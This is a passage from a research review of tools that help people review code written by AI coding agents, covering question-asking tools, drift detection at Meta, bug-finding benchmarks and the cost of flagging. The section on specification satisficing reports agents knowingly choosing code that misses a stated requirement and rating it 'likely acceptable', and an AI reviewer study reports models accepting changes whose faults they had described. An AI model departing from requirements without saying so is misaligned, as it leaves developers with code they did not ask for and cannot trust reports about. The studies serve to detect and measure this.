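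The programmer can read arguments for each answer, follow links to the relevant code, and add a comment. Aporia shows five questions at a time, because early users found more than that overwhelming. It saves every answer in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests for each one. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, an agent writes the code and runs the tests.

Fourteen programmers each used Aporia for one task and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for another. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to decide who could see each part of a paper's page, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers. Afterwards, participants described the rules they thought the code followed, without looking at it. The researchers then compared these descriptions with the code.

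| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that participants did not mention, on average | 1.71 | 2.57 |

The difference in conflicts was statistically significant, but the difference in unmentioned rules was not. One participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open its PDF. This gap is serious because a reviewer might approve the change believing that it protects the papers.

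Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and nine of the 14 said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. They rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness but the tests 3.3, and 11 said they didn't always use the tests that either tool wrote.

Answering a question doesn't guarantee that someone has thought about it. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the website had no data on mentoring or funding. Aporia can also fail to ask about an important decision, which Kasibatla and colleagues consider an open problem.

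The experiment also mainly measured whether people understood the code, not whether the code was good. Someone could know exactly how a program stores passwords without realising that the method is weak. The participants planned the feature themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a colleague who later reviews the change would benefit. Attaching the Decision Bank to the change would at least let that colleague see which choices a person had made and which the agent had made alone.

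### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent makes too many small choices to ask about all of them. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a way to select the questions that matter. The method first looks for questions that are relevant to the task and still unanswered. It then generates programs for the different possible answers and runs them. It selects a question if the programs behave differently.

This serves the same purpose as HiLDe's "significant" label, but the evidence comes from running code rather than from a second model's assessment. In the timetable task from the silent-defect experiment, one program would merge classes that meet at 10:00 and the other would keep them apart, so it would make sense for the tool to ask which the developer wanted. On a benchmark of such questions, CONTRA had the highest F1 of the methods compared with each of the four agents tested, including one built on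 GPT-5.5.

Running the programs might not reveal every critical decision. An ordinary login test, for example, would show no difference between SHA-256 and `scrypt`. A tool would probably need a separate check for security and efficiency.

The form of the question also matters. In the user study for *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), people were 38% more accurate when answering multiple-choice questions about what a program should do than when supplying the correct output for a given input. Part of the difference probably came from having to type tables by hand when supplying outputs. Still, the result supports HiLDe's and Aporia's approach of offering answers to choose from.

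### Asking an agent where it departed from the request

Some of an agent's choices are about whether to follow an instruction exactly. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases where an agent considers an option that meets a requirement but then chooses one that does not. In one task, a function had to correct the failed fields in a record and preserve the others. The agent planned to merge in all the new data, which could overwrite good fields, and described this in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable".

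Their method, SatisFix, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. A message asks it to list any requirement it decided to handle differently, what it plans to do instead, and why. The agent then checks each item against the original request and decides whether to change its plan. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent reported 90 such choices in 61 of 113 tasks:

| The agent's reason | Choices reported |
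|---|---|
| The requirement can be interpreted another way | 36 |
| Some of the cases it covers will not arise | 22 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 |

Over four runs, SatisFix raised the share of tasks the agent completed correctly from 44% to 50%. The gain depended on how the message was worded. SatisFix treats the agent as an adviser by presenting the message as coming from the people who wrote the task, who might want to revise their description. Afterwards, it tells the agent that the message wasn't really from them. When Wang and Zhang asked the agent directly instead, the success rate was 43%, no better than without the method.

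These reports could be very useful in code review, although Wang and Zhang didn't give them to developers or reviewers. Each one lists a requirement, a possible departure from it and a reason, which is most of what someone needs to judge drift. A developer might accept the reason "this case will not arise" for a prototype but reject it for a payment system.

However, an empty report is not a reason to trust the code. In the 52 tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna reported no such choice, its code failed 58% of the time, compared with 44% in the other 61. SatisFix also prompts the agent only once, before it writes the code, so it can't reveal decisions the agent makes while writing.

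### When to interrupt the developer

Stopping for every decision would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 developers who use coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who stepped in while an agent was working mostly did so to correct a misunderstood task, and less often to stop a risky action. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm what the developer wants before acting.

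Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to check in with the developer. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the edit, its effect on security, and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar actions. Depending on the score, it goes ahead silently, goes ahead and adds a line to a summary, or stops to ask. The model can also pause on its own to explain a design choice, and developers can set fixed rules, such as never editing a particular folder.

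Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented developers and used an AI model to judge which of 11 edits needed a check-in. For a cautious developer, Hedwig stopped at all four edits that needed one and at two that didn't. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, stopped at two of the four. For a permissive developer, none of the edits needed a check-in, but Hedwig still stopped four times. The experiment included only 11 edits and no real users, so it is weak evidence of how well Hedwig works.

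Learning from approvals is also risky. Wu and colleagues found that many developers approve actions without looking closely, and a tool that counted only approvals would treat careless ones as a reason to ask less often. Hedwig also considers how carefully a developer reviews changes.

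## Selecting the regions of a large change that need review

Token highlights suit a completion of a few lines, but not a change of several hundred. In a change of 400 lines with ten tokens on each, a tool that highlights 2% of the tokens leaves 80 marks. The reviewer has to look at every mark and work out which ones belong to the same problem. Many faults also have no single wrong token. For example, an agent might change what a function returns without updating the code that calls it in another file, and each file would look correct on its own.

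Long changes also tire people. In a survey for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a study of how review tools order files, reviewers described spending too long on minor files and rushing through critical ones. One said, "I just skip if I get too tired." Some wanted the tool to put the most important files first.

Tools for large changes therefore rank *regions*. A region is a block of neighbouring lines that a reviewer can judge as a unit, such as a function, or a condition and the code that depends on it. The tools show only the few highest-ranked regions, with a reason for each.

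A team can also rank whole changes before anyone opens them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of those asked about coping strategies said they sort their review queue by importance or by where they can add the most value. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a running service. The paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the changes that cause incidents would go unflagged. The score also covers the change as a whole, so it doesn't show a reviewer which of several hundred lines to read.

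Meta's ARCTIC system, which Maddila and colleagues presented in July 2026, gives the reviewer a summary of what the developer wanted, a drift score, and a short list of regions within the change to check.

### Inferring what the developer wanted

ARCTIC starts by listing the developer's intents, which are the reasons for the change. Maddila and colleagues distinguish an intent from a summary. For example, "Added a 5-second timeout" summarises an edit, but the intent might be to stop the application from hanging when another service doesn't respond.

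A model infers the intents from the developer's conversation with the agent, the agent's plan, the title and description of the change, and linked documents. It isn't given the code, because it might then infer that the developer wanted whatever the agent wrote.

The researchers tested this step on 121 AI-generated changes whose intents one of them had written out by hand. A single prompt found 89% of the intents, and 85% of those it listed were right. An agent that could search for more context scored 88% on both measures but used more than six times as many tokens, so the single prompt is probably good enough for most changes. Another model judged which answers matched the handwritten intents, so these figures are somewhat uncertain.

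### Measuring drift

ARCTIC then checks the code against the intents:

1. A model reads only the code and writes a numbered list of what the change does. Maddila and colleagues call this *backtranslation*.
2. A second prompt compares that list with the intents. It marks each intent as met, partly met or unmet, and looks for unrequested edits that are risky or clearly out of scope.
3. The result is a drift score from 0 to 100 and one of five labels, from "perfect alignment" to "major drift".

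For the password function near the start of this report, the list might include checking the password's length, hashing the password, logging the user out everywhere and saving the record. Logging the user out matches no intent, so the model has to decide whether it is risky. If the code didn't check the length, the intent to check it would have no matching item on the list, so drift detection can reveal missing code.

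It is less suited to finding small mistakes. The description "Rejects passwords that are too short" fits the faulty `<=` in that function about as well as the correct `<`, so a change could easily have a low drift score and still contain a silent defect.

On 118 changes that people had scored by hand, ARCTIC chose the same label as the human 64% of the time, and its score differed from theirs by about 10 points on average. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring labels. It did well at the extremes of the scale but recognised only 7 of the 20 changes with moderate drift and 9 of the 25 with significant drift. It labelled 21 changes as perfectly aligned, and the human scorers agreed on 20 of them. The last result matters most in practice because a low drift score can help a change avoid review by a colleague.

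### What human and AI reviewers comment on

Maddila and colleagues sorted review comments into six themes to decide what the list of regions should contain. A model drafted the themes from 18,000 past reviews at Meta, and two researchers checked them. A model then labelled by theme 2,000 comments by people, 2,000 by Meta's existing AI reviewer, and 712 AI comments that developers had found useful enough to act on.

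| Theme | Human comments | AI comments | AI comments that developers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

The first two columns aren't quite comparable, because the human sample included only comments that led to a code change, while the AI sample also included comments that developers had ignored. People may also write many style comments that nobody acts on, which the human sample would have excluded. When the researchers applied a similar filter to the AI comments, the large gap between the columns almost disappeared.

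The table also shows shares rather than totals, so an AI reviewer that writes ten times as many comments as people do could raise as many security problems even if they made up a much smaller share of its comments. Still, the difference probably isn't due only to Meta's data. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that AI tools and human reviewers raise different kinds of issues, and that the tools are better at catching some kinds of human-raised issues than others.

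### How Spotlight chooses regions

Spotlight, the part of ARCTIC that ranks regions, prioritizes correctness, security and performance. It works in two passes. In the first, a model reads the change, its title and description, the full contents of the edited files, and the rules of any software framework involved. The model then proposes regions that may need attention.

In the second pass, a critic checks every proposal. It keeps a region only if the claim about the code is correct, the comment fits the purpose of the change and the framework's rules, the author could act on it, and a senior engineer would probably accept it. Spotlight gives each remaining region a theme, a severity level and a short explanation of what to check. It sorts the regions by severity and shows the top few, and reviewers can still open the full list of changed files below them.

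The researchers tested Spotlight on 298 real changes that developers had written with AI assistants. Human reviewers had pointed out at least one real problem in 208 of them. The other 90 were "clean" final versions of changes whose earlier problems the developers had fixed. Spotlight and Meta's existing AI reviewer both ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
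| **208 changes with a known problem** | | |
| Correctly judged that the change needed a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Had a real fault's location among the top five findings | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Precision | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Hit rate | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| **All 298 changes** | | |
| Correctly judged whether the change needed a comment | 45.4% | 59.4% |
| Precision | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Hit rate | 25.5% | 25.4% |
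| **Time to first result** | 336 seconds | 55 seconds |

Spotlight's top five findings included the location of a real fault in about 20 of the 208 problematic changes, compared with about 6 for the existing reviewer. But in the other 188 or so, someone who read only those five regions would have missed every fault that the human reviewers had reported.

Over all 298 changes, Spotlight's precision and hit rate were no better than the existing reviewer's. If the overall score for judging whether a change needs a comment is a simple average, the published figures imply that Spotlight commented on about 34 of the 90 clean changes and the existing reviewer on only about 4. Part of Spotlight's advantage on problematic changes may therefore come from commenting more readily. These estimates suggest a different explanation from that of Maddila and colleagues, who say that both tools handle clean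 changes well, which shrinks the overall difference between them.

The speed is a clear improvement, since a reviewer is more likely to wait one minute than six. But the researchers compared Spotlight only with one weak tool. They didn't test it against a simple rule, such as showing the longest new functions, or measure whether reviewers found more faults when they used it.

### What happened when Meta used ARCTIC

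Meta introduced ARCTIC in stages in spring 2026. Engineers approved 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. In the final stage, authors could confirm that some of their own changes were correct and add them to the product without waiting for a colleague's review, provided ARCTIC's checks raised no concerns. Authors did this for 37% of the eligible changes.

Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch. However, developers later reverted (undid) 0.33% of these changes, about twice the 0.17% for ordinary ones. In 1,000 changes, these rates would amount to about three reverts and two reverts, so a few cases could explain the gap, and people sometimes revert code that has no fault. But ARCTIC had already screened the self-reviewed changes for problems, so one would expect fewer reverts among them than among ordinary changes.

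Teams opted in to early access, and authors decided whether to review their own work, so the comparison is hard to interpret in either direction. A defect is also attributed only if somebody notices the problem and traces it to the right change, so a finding of no attributed defects doesn't rule out defects.

Adams and colleagues report a much better result for RADAR, another Meta system, which approves some low-risk changes without human review. The more than 535,000 changes it has processed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects for routine work, such as removing unused code, and these changes would probably have caused few problems under ordinary review too.

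ARCTIC's drift score may have influenced authors. Across 193 pairs of successive versions of a change, all with an earlier version that scored above 25, the score fell by an average of 11.8 points. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because changes chosen for a high score on an imprecise measure tend to score lower the next time.

Authors who saw the score reduced drift by 5.8 points more than those who didn't. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.026 on a one-sided test and 0.063 on another). The authors who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The outcome was ARCTIC's own score, so the result doesn't show that their code had fewer faults.

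### Human comments are an incomplete answer key

One reply to Spotlight's low scores is that human reviewers overlook many faults, so a tool can lose marks for flagging a real problem that they missed. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that a file without comments may be correct, but the reviewer may also have missed something or never opened it. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI reviewers, therefore supplements the problems that people reported with others that models found and its creators verified.

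The best evidence for this reply is *PROBE*, by Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026). They took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked coding agents built on ten models to find bugs in the old copies.

No agent found more than 21% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of those bugs. Counting the unmatched reports as false alarms probably overstates the false-alarm rate, because a panel of AI models that tried to reproduce the bugs in a sample of reports confirmed 84% of those that matched no fix. A person who graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93% of the reports that both could decide.

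In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), human experts judged 150 comments by AI review tools on real pull requests and found that 91 (61%) identified a real issue. The two figures measure different tasks, but both are far higher than the precision would be if every unmatched comment were counted as wrong. Spotlight's true precision is probably well above 10.8%.

This argument is a much weaker defense of its hit rate, because an incomplete answer key can't explain why a tool missed faults that are in the key. Other real faults may have taken some of the top five places, but the tool still missed faults that human reviewers had raised and authors went on to fix.

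PROBE also shows that agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs:

| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unusual value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for a kind of input the program should support | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

In the silent-defect experiment, the `<=` that merged back-to-back classes was a wrong comparison, a kind of bug that agents often report. The code that ignored refunds was closer to the third type, which agents report much less often than maintainers fix. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, or that a person has to see on the screen, were also rarer in the agents' reports.

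A real bug isn't always worth a reviewer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years, though they may not know about some of them. But if a tool shows only five regions, it can fill all five with real but trivial bugs and leave out an important one.

How a tool divides up the code also greatly affects how many bugs it finds. When an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 examined each project in a single session, it reported 86 bugs across all 20 projects and found 0.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Giving each session a small group of files raised that share to 5.3%, and adding background on the project raised it to 7.9%. A builder could try this on a large change by examining a few related files at a time and then ranking all the findings together.

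### What agents miss in their own code

If a model chooses the regions, reviewers will tend not to look closely at code whose faults the model can't detect. Two studies from November 2026 tested how serious this problem is.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of changes from open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a fault and a later one repaired it. The researchers gave an agent only the task for the first change, then ran the tests for that task and for the later repair.

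Across 11 models, agents completed the original task 60.7% of the time, but they completed it and avoided the later fault only 14.8% of the time. The difficulty was mostly in noticing the fault. Five of the models completed the task and avoided the fault 19.9% of the time without help, but repaired the fault 91.2% of the time when given a description of it.

One task was to swap two steps in a Python library. Some users pass the library a generator, a source of values that a program can read only once. After the change, the library read it twice and got nothing the second time. The repair took one line, but all 11 models missed the problem. Agents also did worse when a fault silently produced a wrong answer (12.5%) than when it caused an error message (18.5%).

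These tasks are harder than ordinary work because human programmers and reviewers had missed all the faults, so the 14.8% figure is not an estimate of how often agents write sound code. It does suggest that agents often overlook the same things people do, and a second opinion would be most useful in those cases.

The researchers also had three models review their finished code and repair anything they found:

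| Model | Completed the task | After self-review | Completed it and avoided the fault | After self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 69.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

Self-review helped the agents avoid more of the later faults, but their extra edits also broke working code. This is a reason to have the model flag suspicious regions and let a person decide whether to edit them. A mistaken flag wastes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't damage the code.

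### Reviewers that notice a fault and accept it

In the other study, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 changes passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The models could read the project and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

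| Wrong changes accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. The models rarely rejected good code, with rates between 6% and 20%.

The written comments were more useful than the verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the fault. At high effort, Haiku rejected 17 of the 55 wrong changes for the faults that made them wrong, and accepted 16 others after describing their faults. An interface that shows regions only when the AI reviewer rejects a change would have hidden 16 of these 33 descriptions.

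The models may have had good reasons to accept some of these changes. An AI model that checked the original task descriptions judged that 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed a test for behaviour the description didn't require. It found only six that clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. Six cases are too few to determine how good the reviewers are, but the uncertainty is a reason to show the comment to a person, who may know whether the behaviour matters.

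### Whether a second model helps

Having one model write the code and another choose the regions helps most when the two models miss different faults. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, 9% will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30% will when they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers from the same model family as the writer will miss nearly the same faults, because they have learned from much the same data.

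Models from different companies may share blind spots too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of answers to standard tests, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Paina and colleagues found a similar pattern for bugs. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on each project. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but a 5% chance of finding one that none of them had.

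*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether, and suggests approving a change only when several agents built on different models agree. It acknowledges that an agent may miss the kind of security fault it tends to write. PROBE's results suggest that adding models would help less than their number implies. A second model is still worth trying, but agreement between the two isn't strong evidence that the remaining code is safe.

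### Giving the tool more than the code

Spotlight has a change's title and description but doesn't read the conversation that ARCTIC uses to infer intent. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer does better with the agent's full record, which includes the developer's request, the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their results.

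Three coding agents each completed 113 tasks. The researchers used a model to compare the results with a correct solution and list 882 problems. They then measured how many of these problems a reviewer running GPT-5.6 Sol found:

| What the reviewer received besides the code | Share of problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| Only the messages between the developer and the agent | 29.0% |
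| The full record, which it first had to turn into a list of questions to check | 30.4% |

The record can help a reviewer decide what to test, even when the agent's explanation is wrong. In one example, an agent adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another, said in its messages that users' own conversion functions would still work. The reviewer tested this claim with a function that always returned 999, but the new feature returned 1 because it was ignoring the user's function.

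Simply giving the reviewer the full record helped much less, perhaps because it opened only about a tenth of it. The messages alone gave most of the benefit and used fewer tokens than the list of questions. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent's record, because the reviewer that received only the code didn't have the original request. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the developer had asked for.

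The reviewer found 16% to 17% of the problems in code written by its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 24% to 28% in code from the other two models. This could be because the model misses the same kinds of problems when reviewing as it does when writing. It could also be because GPT-5.6 Sol's code had only about half as many listed problems as the other models' code, and its problems may have been harder to find.

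Fixed rules can protect against some of the problems that different models all miss. RADAR always sends certain changes to a human reviewer, including any that touch code covered by US financial-reporting law, even when its AI models rate them as safe. A tool that ranks regions could likewise always select edits to login, payment and permission code for review, even if its model flags no problems in them.

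## Choosing how much to flag

A tool that ranks the lines or regions of a change still needs a cutoff for flagging them, and catching more faults usually means more false alarms.

### A change with ten faulty lines

Suppose an agent writes a change of 1,000 lines, 10 of which are faulty. A tool scores every line, and its builder is choosing between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hit rate | Share of correct lines flagged | Faults flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
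|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 1% | 3 | 10 | 13 | 23% |
| Medium | 60% | 5% | 6 | 50 | 56 | 11% |
| Loose | 80% | 20% | 8 | 198 | 206 | 4% |

With the strict threshold, the tool flags only 1% of the correct lines, but 77% of its flags are false alarms. The change has 99 correct lines for every faulty one, so even a tiny share of the correct lines can outnumber a large share of the faulty ones:

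```
real faults     faulty lines          hit rate
------------ = -------------- × ------------------------------
false alarms    correct lines    share of correct lines flagged
```

For the strict threshold, the ratio of real faults to false alarms is (10 / 990) × (30% / 1%), or about three to ten. If 100 of the 1,000 lines were faulty, the same threshold would flag 30 faults and 9 correct lines, a precision of 77%. A builder who tests a tool on code with unusually many faults will therefore overestimate its precision on ordinary changes.

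The problem remains even with very good reviewers. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs. When asked to explain and fix any problem, they rejected about 99% of the buggy programs and 6% of the correct ones. At these rates, 12% of the rejections would concern correct code if 30 of every 100 programs were buggy, 35% if 10 were, and about 85% if one was.

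Some apparent false alarms in that experiment were real faults. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check of the labels. Without that correction, the 35% would have been 59%.

Serious failures are rarer still. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in every 1,000 changes at Meta cause an outage. One of the company's models catches just over 40% of these by flagging the 10% of changes it rates riskiest. In 10,000 changes, it would flag 1,000 and catch about 8 of the 20 that cause outages. More than 99% of the flagged changes would not cause an outage.

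### When one flag is worth checking

Low precision doesn't necessarily make a flag useless. A reviewer should check it if the expected saving is greater than the cost of looking:

```
p × L × d > c
```

Here *p* is the probability that the code is wrong, *L* is the loss if the fault gets through, *d* is the chance that inspection catches it, and *c* is the effort inspection takes. Measuring both *L* and *c* in minutes makes them easy to compare. Dividing both sides by *L* × *d* gives the lowest probability that justifies inspection, *c* / (*L* × *d*).

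Suppose each check takes a reviewer 2 minutes and catches the fault half the time. That rate is plausible because the programmers tested by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions, even though they knew which line to check.

| Loss if the fault gets through | Worth checking if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 0.7% |
| 60 minutes | 6.7% |
| 5 minutes | 80% |

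To choose a threshold, the builder should apply the rule to the flags that each looser setting would add. The average precision of the whole list hides how poor the last few flags are. In the 1,000-line change, moving from medium to loose adds 150 flags but only two faults:

| Step | Flags added | Faults added | Chance that an added flag is right | Saving per flag, 600-minute faults | Saving per flag, 60-minute faults |
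|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to strict | 13 | 3 | 23% | 70 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Strict to medium | 43 | 3 | 7% | 21 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Medium to loose | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4 minutes | 0.4 minutes |

Each flag takes 2 minutes to check. If every fault would waste 600 minutes, even the loose threshold is worthwhile, despite its precision of 4%. For 60-minute faults, the medium threshold is barely worthwhile and the loose one is not. For 5-minute faults, even flags at the strict threshold would save only about 0.6 minutes each, so the reviewer would do better without them.

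Besides calibrated probabilities, the rule needs an estimate of the loss. A team could start with a few rough categories, such as payment code, internal tools and display text, and estimate the loss for each from what past faults cost to repair.

False alarms may also do harm beyond the time it takes to check them. In December 2025, OpenAI published a similar rule for its AI code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). That rule subtracts a separate penalty for each false alarm as well as one for checking, but the paper doesn't give values. If each false alarm did harm equal to one extra minute of the reviewer's time, for example by making the reviewer trust the tool less, the lowest probability at which a 60-minute fault is worth flagging would rise from 6.7% to 9.7%. The extra flags at the medium threshold would then no longer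 be worth showing.

A builder can also make flags easier to check by asking the model for an explanation and a fix instead of only a verdict. Based on Farrag's experiment, this would add about two false alarms per 100 programs if 10 of them were buggy. When the models correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed the task's tests, and AI judges found that almost all the explanations identified the right defect. A reviewer who can run a suggested fix may need much less time per flag, but Farrag did not measure how long people took.

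### Ranking flags within a time budget

Checking the 206 flags from the loose threshold would take almost seven hours at 2 minutes each. The inspection rule is applied to each flag separately, so it can call for far more checking than anyone has time for. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time should rank the flags by *p* × *L* × *d* / *c* and start with those that save the most per minute.

Suppose a reviewer has 10 minutes and a tool has found five suspicious regions:

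| Region | *p* | *L* (minutes) | *d* | *c* (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 4% | 3,000 | 0.4 | 6 | 48 | 8.0 |
| Comparison in booking code | 30% | 60 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Misspelled label | 80% | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Date conversion | 20% | 120 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Payment retry | 5% | 600 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

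All five pass the inspection rule, but checking them all would take 23 minutes. A reviewer who starts with the most likely errors would check the label, the comparison and the date conversion, for an expected saving of 24.6 minutes, and would have too little time left for the permission check. A reviewer who ranks by saving per minute would start with the permission check and still have time for the comparison and the label, for a total expected saving of 60.6 minutes.

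The permission check comes first even though it is probably correct, which is another reason to tell reviewers that a flag doesn't mean a definite error.

### What changes if extra flags reduce attention

So far, *d* has stayed the same however many flags there are. But a reviewer with 200 flags may check each one less carefully than a reviewer with 10. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* starts at 0.5 and every flag lowers it by 1% of its current value. In the 1,000-line change, the results would be:

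| Threshold | Faults flagged | Faults caught if *d* stays at 0.5 | *d* after the fall | Faults caught if *d* falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 6 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| Loose | 8 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

With constant attention, the loose threshold catches the most faults. With falling attention, it catches the fewest, even though it flags the most.

An extra flag now has a second cost, because it makes the reviewer less likely to catch the faults that the tool has already flagged. It is worth adding only if:

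```
p × L × d_new  −  (d_old − d_new) × S  >  c
```

*S* is the total of *p* × *L* for the flags already on the list. At the strict threshold, the list is expected to contain three faults. If *L* is 600 minutes for each, *S* is 1,800 minutes. A fourteenth flag lowers *d* by about 0.0044, which adds 7.9 minutes of expected loss from faults that the reviewer no longer catches. The new flag therefore needs a probability of at least 3.8% to be worth showing, compared with 0.7% under the simple rule.

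### Evidence that attention falls

The 1% is invented, and no published study appears to have measured the real figure for code review. Measuring it would require giving reviewers the same AI-written change with different numbers of flags. In the closest studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of highlight with almost the same total length, so they tested which code to highlight and not how much. Villavicencio and colleagues varied how detailed the uncertainty information was.

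Still, users of such tools complain that they flag too much. One of Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants did not want to see "a sea of color", and many developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues complained of too many AI comments. HiLDe shows only a handful of highlights.

The best measurements of how people respond to growing numbers of alerts come from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders that 112 primary-care clinicians received from their records system. Clinicians who got more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those who got fewer accepted 26.7%. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate.

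This study was observational, and clinicians who received many reminders may have had sicker patients or less useful reminders. Ignoring a useless reminder is the right response. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. In their own data, clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the other reminders, which doesn't fit a simple theory of overload.

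Repetition seems to be a separate problem. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient, but acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that a code review tool should avoid repeating a flag after every revision once someone has dealt with it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 16% of developers often saw duplicate AI comments.

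Code reviewers pay less attention to each file as a change grows. *Does Order Matter?* analysed 330,343 pull requests with more than one file and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file receiving any comment by about 8.7%. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and the effect of adding flags may differ from that of adding files.

The order in which people see code also affects which defects they find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last. They were 64% more likely to find a defect in the first file than in the last. The effect was significant only for the harder of the two defects, an unhandled corner case. The most valuable flags should therefore come first, especially those that take some thought.

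### How often developers act on AI comments

Some flags take the form of comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 71% of them as resolved. The rate was 73% for Copilot, 67% for Cursor and 55% for Codex.

To compare types of comment, the researchers also counted a comment as useful if a developer said they had fixed the problem but hadn't marked it as resolved. They left out comments that only an AI agent had resolved. On this measure, developers acted on about 67% of comments about faulty behaviour and 74% of those about maintainability, which covers readability, structure and documentation. They acted on 76% of comments that included replacement code, against 65% of those without it. Including replacement code made more difference for faulty behaviour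 (74% against 61%) than for maintainability (76% against 67%).

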